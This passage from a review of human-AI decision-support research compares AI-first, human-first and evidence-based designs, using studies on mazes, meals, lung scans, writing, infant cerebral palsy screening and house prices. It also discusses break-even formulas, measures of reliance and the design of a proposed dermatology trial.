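Higher pay also led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions. In the fourth experiment, 114 people earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. By the formula above, a perfect check was worth a fifth of a cent at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one. In the fifth experiment, 76 people valued explanations more when the mazes were harder or the explanations were easier to follow.

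Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why explanations failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier research. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal task, for example, checking the AI's explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. Cognitive forcing instead makes people spend the effort whether or not they would choose to. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, an AI-first screen that makes errors easy to spot could reduce over-reliance without cognitive forcing.

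A maze is an unusually favourable case, though, because anyone can see that a path has gone through a wall. If a skin-lesion tool mistakes a shadow for a blue-whitish veil, the screen doesn't show the error. To catch it, the doctor has to examine the mole and know what a veil looks like.

### Which kind of help teaches people something

Thinking through one case may also prepare the doctor for the next. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested this with lay people who decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on a fact about food, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact came up in three questions. People answered the first without help, the second with help from a simulated AI that was always right, and the third without help again, so the change from the first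 to the third measured what they had learned.

The table gives improvement as a share of what was possible. Someone who goes from 50 to 75 per cent correct has made half the possible improvement and scores 0.5.

| Help with the second question | Improvement while helped | Learning | Learning with no AI help* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation from the start | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
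| Initial answer, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

*In the same experiment, for facts where people learned only whether their answer was correct.

All three kinds of help improved people's answers at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation produced significantly more learning than simple feedback. Gajos and Mamykina repeated that experiment with new participants and got the same result.

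People could learn from the explanations. When they received them as feedback after answering, with no AI involved, their learning scores were between 0.32 and 0.35. The problem was probably that showing a recommendation let people skip the explanation. Someone told only that avocados are high in fat still has to find the avocado and work out which meal to choose, but if the screen also names the meal, she can select it without thinking about avocados.

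The human-first result is more surprising, because those participants had already tried the question themselves. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that the participants may have accepted or rejected the recommendation without combining the new information with what they knew. A doctor can work hard on her provisional judgement and still read the AI's response carelessly.

This is some of the best evidence for withholding the answer, but it has gaps. The AI in the experiments was never wrong, so it couldn't teach people anything false, and learning was measured only within a short session. The explanation-only screen also had green arrows pointing to the explanation, while the other AI screens had arrows pointing to the answer. The benefit was uneven too, with a learning score from the explanation alone of 0.39 for people who enjoy demanding thought and 0.26 for those who enjoy it less.

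### Medical students learning to read lung scans

In *Tool and Tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 336 second-year medical students at West China Hospital a lecture on lung disease, followed by a 25-minute recorded lesson on reading scans. For half the students, the lesson included ten cases annotated by an AI. The researchers call this using AI as a tutor, although a human lecturer did the teaching.

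The students then judged whether the nodules (small growths) in 30 chest scans were cancerous. Fifteen of the scans showed cancer. Half the students worked alone, and half saw the AI's annotations and its estimated probability of cancer, which is an AI-first workflow. The AI, a neural network trained on more than 40,000 cases, was right on 85 per cent of the test scans.

| Use of AI | Overall accuracy | Cancers identified | Harmless nodules identified |
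|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 79% | 57% |
| In the lesson only | 71% | 75% | 67% |
| During the test only | 75% | 71% | 80% |
| In both | 81% | 83% | 79% |

Using AI in only one of the two stages raised accuracy but made students miss more cancers. Without AI, they had wrongly called 43 per cent of the harmless nodules cancerous. With AI in one stage, they called more nodules harmless, including some that were cancerous. Only the students who had AI in both stages improved on both cancerous and harmless nodules.

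The lesson seems to have taught students when to trust the AI. Among students who used the AI during the test, under-reliance was 16 per cent with the AI-annotated lesson and 23 per cent without it, while over-reliance was about the same (34 and 33 per cent). The lesson required 25 minutes of extra effort once, rather than an extra step in every case. Experienced doctors may benefit less, because the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study also received instruction and still combined the AI's predictions badly with their own.

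He and colleagues also point to the risk of skill decay, in which people lose the ability to do work they have handed over to an AI. Their experiment can't show whether this happens, because the students who used AI during the test never took another test without it. The experiment also didn't compare AI-first help with the other two designs, which might preserve skills better by giving doctors more practice.

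### Choosing what to ask people to think about

When a design demands effort, it matters what people apply that effort to. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared cognitive forcing methods in AI-assisted writing, with 214 people in the UK and the United States. For each of five tasks, such as summarising a news article, participants saw a plan and a draft by GPT-4o and judged whether these were ready to use. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft.

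After a first judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both exercises, and a control group did neither. Everyone then judged the work again and gave written feedback.

The group that looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and the group that considered "what if" questions missed the most. That was the only significant difference in over-reliance, so no method significantly beat the control group. The assumptions group also examined more than one step on average, although the exercise required only one. This suggests that people will do some optional checking if it is easy enough.

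Even the advantage of looking for assumptions is uncertain, because the published results conflict. The assumptions group had the highest accuracy in the raw figures but the lowest after statistical adjustment, at 33 per cent compared with 52 per cent for the control group. The adjusted analysis also reverses the raw finding that people were less accurate on tasks with errors, so accuracy may have been scored the wrong way round in that analysis. The paper treats the two sets of results as consistent.

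People misjudged which exercise worked. They rated the combination of both exercises as the most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce over-reliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant said that the "what if" questions interrupted their thinking. Extra thinking may not help if it distracts people from the part of the plan that is wrong.

### What clinicians wanted to check

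*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare account of clinicians using such a tool with real patients. The researchers spent 18 months following the developers of an AI that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a lasting movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Three clinicians at a Norwegian hospital tried it with nine infants. The clinicians saw the AI's estimate only after deciding on further care, so the workflow was human-first.

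The developers expected the clinicians to want technical explanations of the model, but when asked, the clinicians couldn't say what they needed. Their need became clear with the second infant, whom they found slightly worrying but the AI rated at 1 per cent risk. One clinician asked to see what the model had detected in the video, to find out whether they were "thinking alike".

The developers then added a graph showing the estimated risk for each five-second window. For the third infant, the graph rose near the end of the video, so the clinicians watched that part again. They noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when it appears alone. The graph made checking easier because the clinicians could go straight to the relevant seconds, and they used their expertise to judge how much weight to give what they found.

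The most serious disagreement was over the eighth infant. The AI put the risk at 76 per cent, while the clinicians had judged it to be low. One clinician first wondered what she had missed. She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, on which the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely.

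Sporsem and colleagues interpret the tool as a form of evaluative AI because it let clinicians test the output against their own assessment. However, it displayed a single risk score and did not set out evidence for and against each possibility. The clinicians therefore wanted something closer to a mixed design, in which they made their own judgement first and then saw a score they could investigate.

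The graph could also falsely reassure clinicians. A clinician who finds a clenched fist in a high-risk window may assume that the model responded to the fist, but the graph doesn't show what the model responded to. Sporsem and colleagues warn that clinicians could believe the system reasons as they do and give it too much weight. The study does not report which infants turned out to have cerebral palsy, so it can't show whether the extra checking improved decisions. Two of its authors also took part as informants, and one of them may benefit financially if the hospital and university commercialise the system.

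### Which decisions can bear the extra effort

The clinicians rewatched videos for a handful of infants, in a programme where a missed diagnosis could delay treatment during an important period of development. In breast screening, by contrast, a design that added 30 seconds to each reading of a mammogram would add almost 17 hours per 1,000 examinations with two readers. Screening finds cancer in only about six or seven of those 1,000 women, and radiologists would have found most of those cancers anyway.

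High stakes alone don't justify the effort. Missing a cancer is as serious in screening as elsewhere, so *V* in the formula above is large, but extra thought rarely changes the answer, so *q* − *p* is tiny. Human-first and evidence-evaluating designs are more plausible for infrequent, consequential decisions in which the right answer is in doubt, such as whether to remove a suspicious mole. In high-volume screening, radiologists can still give extra thought to selected cases. PRAIM's safety net, for example, prompted them to reconsider an examination only if they had judged it normal but the AI had classified it as highly suspicious.

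People may not make the effort even when it is worthwhile. Checking takes the doctor's effort but mostly benefits the patient, so the doctor may skip a check that would be worth making if she counted the patient's benefit too. A clinic that adopts either of the more demanding designs would probably have to allow more time for each appointment. Otherwise, busy doctors may enter a hasty first answer or click past the evidence.

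## How to compare the designs fairly

The AI's error rate can determine which design performs best in an experiment. A high error rate, as in Le and colleagues' house-price experiment, favours designs that make people follow the AI less. Hussein Keke and colleagues' puzzles used an AI that was never wrong, which favours designs that make people follow it more. A fair comparison has to measure how well people do separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

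### The break-even rule

Suppose an AI is right with probability *p*. When it is right, people in an AI-first workflow are more accurate than people using a rival design by *G* percentage points, because they accept more good advice. When it is wrong, they are less accurate by *L* points, because they accept more bad advice. Over all cases,

AI-first advantage = *p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

The AI-first workflow is therefore more accurate when *p* × *G* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *L*. The designs tie when

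*p* = *L* / (*G* + *L*)

Fogliato and colleagues, for example, studied veterinary radiologists. On the findings least open to dispute, when the AI was right, the AI-first group was right 96 per cent of the time and the human-first group 94 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62 and 66 per cent. *G* is therefore 2 percentage points and *L* is 4, so the break-even point is 4/6, or about 67 per cent.

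That threshold is very uncertain. The researchers rounded their percentages to whole numbers, so *G* could be anywhere from 1 to 3 and *L* from 3 to 5, which puts the break-even point between 50 and 83 per cent. Sampling error matters more, with standard errors of about 1.4 points for *G* and 4.5 for *L*. The AI-first order may therefore have no disadvantage on wrong advice, or a much larger one than estimated. The researchers also chose this set of findings after seeing their results.

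The rule also treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose the AI errs mostly by labelling melanomas harmless, and missing a melanoma does ten times as much harm as removing a harmless mole. Multiplying *L* by 10 then moves the break-even point from 67 to 95 per cent.

### House prices and the hidden prediction

The same rule applies when comparing a recommendation with evidence on every option. In Le and colleagues' experiment, when the prediction was correct, people who saw it as a recommendation accepted it 82.2 per cent of the time. People who saw evidence on all three prices, but not the prediction, chose the predicted price 75.6 per cent of the time. *G* is therefore 6.6 percentage points.

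When the model was wrong, 26.1 per cent of answers in the recommendation group and 46.7 per cent in the evidence group differed from its prediction. If all the differing answers were correct, *L* would be 46.7 − 26.1 = 20.6, and the break-even point would be 20.6 / 27.2, or about 76 per cent.

The true break-even point is probably lower, because some people who rejected a wrong price will have picked the other wrong one. If only half of them picked the right one, *L* would be 10.3 and the break-even point would be 61 per cent. So 76 per cent is an upper limit if both groups were equally good at finding the right price after rejecting the wrong one. If the evidence made people better at this, the limit could be higher.

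Sampling error is also large. The 95 per cent interval for *G* runs from about 1 to 12 points, and that alone could put the 76 per cent figure anywhere from 63 to 94 per cent.

### What happens as AI improves

Both examples favour the AI-first workflow for an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, if *G* and *L* stay the same at that accuracy. But *G* and *L* come from people using a particular AI, and they may change with its accuracy. Someone who rarely catches the AI in a mistake has less reason to check it, which could make *L* larger. On the other hand, a more accurate AI's mistakes may be harder to spot under any design, which could make *L* smaller.

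*G* matters more at this level of accuracy. If an AI is right 95 per cent of the time and *L* stays at 20.6, the designs tie when *G* is about 1.1. *G* could plausibly fall from 6.6 to that level, because people who come to trust a very accurate AI may follow its evidence almost as readily as its recommendation. Neither experiment can show whether this would happen, because each used one AI at one error rate.

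If the AI is accurate enough, it can also outperform the person using it. An AI working alone scores 100 per cent when it is right and zero when it is wrong, so the rule applies to it as well. With the veterinary figures, the AI alone would be more accurate than the AI-first radiologists if it was right more than 62 / (62 + 4), or 94 per cent, of the time. The AI-first order is therefore the most accurate of the three options only when *p* is between about 67 and 94 per cent.

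Based on the house-price figures, there is no level of AI accuracy at which giving people a recommendation would work better than both giving them evidence and using the model alone. This assumes that people in both groups are equally good at finding the right price after rejecting a wrong one. As accuracy rose, the model alone would overtake both groups before the recommendation group overtook the evidence group. High AI accuracy is therefore a reason to prefer a recommendation only if a person has to make the final decision, for example because the law requires it.

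### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance has no clear meaning when people see no recommendation. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance only for cases where a person sees a recommendation that differs from their own answer. Its reanalysis of an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews left out the groups that saw only explanations.

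A group without AI would show how often people make the same mistakes as the AI on their own. If unaided doctors give the AI's wrong answer in 40 per cent of the cases it gets wrong, and doctors given evidence do so in 50 per cent, the evidence probably accounts for the extra 10 percentage points. Researchers can also report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. These figures are comparable across designs, and the break-even rule requires them.

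Recording a provisional judgement gives more detail, but researchers disagree about how to use it. Raees and Papangelis call the broad definition of over-reliance "traditional". They use "appropriateness" for the stricter definition, which covers only cases where the person and the AI first disagreed. Two of the experiments they reviewed used a third approach, "dominance", which classifies every combination by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed.

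| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |

The same behaviour can therefore count as appropriate reliance in one paper and over-reliance in another, so their rates are not comparable.

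Asking for a first answer also changes the behaviour that researchers want to measure, because it turns an AI-first workflow into a human-first one. Rosbach and colleagues partly avoided this by collecting the unaided answers weeks earlier, but researchers who do this need a second unaided reading to measure how much answers vary between readings without AI.

### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

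A doctor can follow the AI the right number of times but in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate errors in how often people follow the AI from errors in which cases they follow it. They do this by comparing a person's score with the score an ideal decision-maker could have achieved by choosing between the person's own answers and the AI's.

Suppose a doctor and an AI each decide whether 100 moles need removing. They are both right on 60 and both wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 30, with the AI right on 20 and the doctor right on 10. The AI alone scores 80 and the doctor alone 70. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would score 90.

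After seeing the AI's answers, the doctor adopts 22 of the 30 that differ from hers. Seventeen are right and five are wrong, so she finishes with 82. An ideal decision-maker who also had to adopt exactly 22 would take all 20 right answers and two wrong ones, for a score of 88. The framework divides each shortfall by the 10 points that an ideal combination could add to the AI's score:

reliance loss = (90 − 88) / 10 = 0.2

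discrimination loss = (88 − 82) / 10 = 0.6

The doctor lost 8 points, mostly because she failed to tell good advice from bad and only a little because she followed the AI too often. By the traditional measure, her over-reliance rate is 75 per cent, because she ends up agreeing with 15 of the AI's 20 wrong answers. That rate might lead a designer to discourage her from using the AI, but this could recover at most 2 of the 8 points unless it also made her better at choosing when to follow it.

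Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed Bansal and colleagues' experiment with law-school test questions. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this caused very little loss. The large loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to accept its answers, and explanations did not significantly reduce it. In the hotel-review experiment, people had a smaller discrimination loss when told how accurate the AI was than when shown a heatmap of important words, but the reliance loss was similar.

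The measure is promising for comparing the designs because each design is meant to improve discrimination. However, it requires the person's own answer to each case, which is difficult to collect. The ideal score is also hard to estimate when every photograph or text is different. One method assumes that the correct answer to every case is knowable, which exaggerates how much people could have gained and counts bad luck as poor discrimination. The researchers used this method for their main results, but reached the same conclusions with a more conservative one.

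Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton's 2021 experiment on rearrest predictions found no clear difference in accuracy between the AI-first and human-first orders. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed it, they found that the best achievable scores differed between the two groups. Similar accuracy may therefore conceal a difference in how well each group used the information available to it.

### Person alone or AI alone

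Many experiments compare people who have AI help with people who don't. Others compare people who have AI help with the AI alone. The same result can be better than one baseline and worse than the other. In Everett and colleagues' trial, for example, the AI-first physicians scored about 10 points higher than physicians without AI and 2 points lower than the AI alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Its main finding, as summarised in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), was that human-AI teams performed worse on average than the better of the person and the AI alone. Beating the better of the two is a demanding test, because a team can do much better than the person alone and still do worse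 than the AI alone.

Newer reviews focus on clinicians who use language models. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) covers 15 studies with 498 physicians. Physicians with a language model were more accurate than those without one by 0.20 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.12 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, the average physician with a model would do better than about 58 per cent of physicians without one.

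Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, also looked at studies that included the AI alone, and found that clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that the same review found assisted clinicians did better than unassisted ones on several diagnostic measures, but that the effects varied widely and there was a substantial risk of publication bias, which arises when studies with favourable results are more likely to be published.

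Doctors working alone are the right baseline for a clinic that has no AI and is deciding whether to buy one. AI alone is the right baseline if the clinic could let the software decide, or wants to know what it gives up by keeping a doctor in charge. With either baseline, finding out which design is best requires testing the designs in the same experiment. If one study finds a small gain over unaided doctors and another finds a large one, the difference may come from the AIs, cases or doctors rather than the designs.

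On some tasks, no design can help much. In the hotel-review experiment, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal combination of their answers would barely have beaten it. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman therefore recommends estimating the possible gain before testing an explanation on people. If the extra information would barely help even an ideal decision-maker, finding no difference is only weak evidence about the explanation.

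The average results may also underestimate what people can do with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' review and found that most gave people little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. Teams did somewhat better in studies that told participants the correct answers as they went along. Explanations were associated with better team performance when people received this feedback and worse performance when they didn't. The studies also differed in other ways, so an experiment would have to vary the feedback directly to confirm its effect.

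### Rare findings and disputed answers

Findings were so rare in the veterinary study that marking nothing would have scored higher on plain accuracy than either group did. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of present findings that people identify and the share of absent findings that they correctly leave unmarked.

| | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
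| AI alone | 94% | 88% |
| AI-first | 91% | 88% |
| Human-first | 90% | 87% |
| Marking nothing | 93% | 50% |

Under balanced accuracy, the AI's lead over the AI-first radiologists disappears, because the AI raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more findings. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the share of present findings correctly identified and the share of absent findings correctly cleared. A clinic that knows the relative harm of a missed disease and a false alarm should weight the two errors by that harm instead.

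The answers treated as correct may also be wrong. The experts who labelled the veterinary X-rays agreed only weakly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44. Their votes decided the correct answers, so one expert's vote could sometimes change an answer.

Random errors in the labels make designs look more alike. If 10 per cent of the labels on a yes-or-no question are wrong, a true difference of 5 points in accuracy appears as 4. Label errors distort measures of over-reliance even more, especially when the AI is accurate. Suppose an AI is right on 95 per cent of cases and 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, independently of the AI's errors. Half of the AI's apparent errors will then be label errors, and doctors who sensibly followed it on those cases will seem to have over-relied on it. Biopsy results or several years of follow-up would provide more reliable labels than a vote among experts.

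### Participants and cases

Experts are scarce, so expert studies tend to be small. Before their study, Fogliato and colleagues calculated that even on favourable assumptions they had only about a 60 per cent chance of detecting a one-point difference in how often the groups agreed with the AI. Differences in accuracy are harder to detect.

Lay people are easier to recruit than doctors, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. The experiments averaged 309 participants, and seven simulated the AI. Novices may differ from doctors in how much they know, how much they care about the outcome and how willing they are to contradict a machine. They also have more to gain from the AI's help. In the mathematical model from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, the same AI output helps a more expert person less, even if both people use it perfectly.

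Experiments usually give doctors a photograph or a written case that already contains the relevant facts. In a clinic, the doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. If the AI shows "naevus" at the start, she might not ask whether the mole has bled, whereas a list of evidence for melanoma might remind her to ask. The order and content of AI help could therefore matter more in practice than with prepared cases.

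*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, found that most of them reported benefits from human-AI teams. But the studies usually measured short-term performance on a task, and seldom what happened to patients or the health system.

### An experiment with all three designs

The main experiments each leave out at least one design. Fogliato et al. and Everett et al. compared AI-first with human-first, but had no group that received evidence without a recommendation. Le et al. and Kornowicz tested evidence without a recommendation, but had no human-first group. Gajos and Mamykina tested close variants of all three designs, but their AI was never wrong, and their explanation-only screen did not give the case for and against each option. These results therefore can't be combined to rank the three designs for the same AI and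 cases.

An experiment that could produce one might ask dermatologists to diagnose moles from photographs and short histories, with random assignment to five groups:

| Group | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Unaided | The doctor makes a diagnosis without AI |
| AI-first | The doctor sees the AI's diagnosis and its probability from the start |
| Human-first | The doctor records a diagnosis, then sees the same AI output and may revise |
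| Evidence on request | The doctor selects any diagnosis and sees evidence for and against it |
| Evidence after a diagnosis | The doctor records a diagnosis, then sees evidence on it and the alternatives, and may revise |

Two groups receive evidence because timing and content are separate choices. Comparing AI-first with human-first tests the effect of timing. Comparing human-first with the group that sees evidence after making a diagnosis tests the effect of content, since both groups commit to an answer before seeing any AI output. The same model would produce the recommendation and the evidence. Its probability should be shown with its recommendation, because evidence might otherwise produce better results only by revealing how unsure the model is.

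The AI's error rate should vary too, to show whether *G* and *L* change with it. Each doctor could judge 60 cases, of which 20 come from a common pool and include three AI errors. The other 40 would contain no AI errors for a third of the doctors, nine for another third and 21 for the rest, giving overall error rates of 5, 20 and 40 per cent. Any difference in how doctors treat the common cases would reflect their experience of the AI, because the cases are the same. The pool should contain several hundred moles, with different doctors seeing different ones, so that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual images.

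For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between two groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of doctors needed is roughly

doctors per group = 15.7 × variance of doctors' scores / difference²

Suppose doctors average 80 per cent and their underlying skill varies with a standard deviation of 6 points. Over 60 cases, the variance of their scores is 6² + (80 × 20) / 60, or about 63. Detecting a difference of 3 points, the size of the gap in Everett and colleagues' trial, would take about 110 doctors per group, or 550 across five groups. If each doctor saw only six cases, it would take about 530 per group. Comparing many pairs of groups would take more doctors, whichever number of cases is used.

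Even with 550 doctors, each group would make only about 110 judgements at each error rate on the common cases that the AI got wrong. That is enough to detect a difference in over-reliance of about 20 points, as in the house-price experiment, but not one of 4 points, as among the veterinary radiologists. Having each doctor use several designs in turn would reduce the number of doctors needed, but what they learned about the AI from one design could affect how they used the next. Green and Chen's participants seem to have learned from the model's figures in this way.

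Before recruiting everyone, the researchers should collect unaided diagnoses from a few doctors and check that ideally combining these with the AI's diagnoses would clearly beat either alone. All participants could then practise on cases with known diagnoses, so they have a chance to learn when to trust the AI.

The main outcome should be accuracy, reported separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong. A clinic could enter those figures and its own AI's accuracy into the break-even rule. The researchers should also report missed melanomas, unnecessary removals, time per case, and a Brier score calculated from the probabilities doctors give to every diagnosis, not only the one they choose. A final set of cases without AI would show whether any design had made the doctors better or worse at diagnosing moles on their own.
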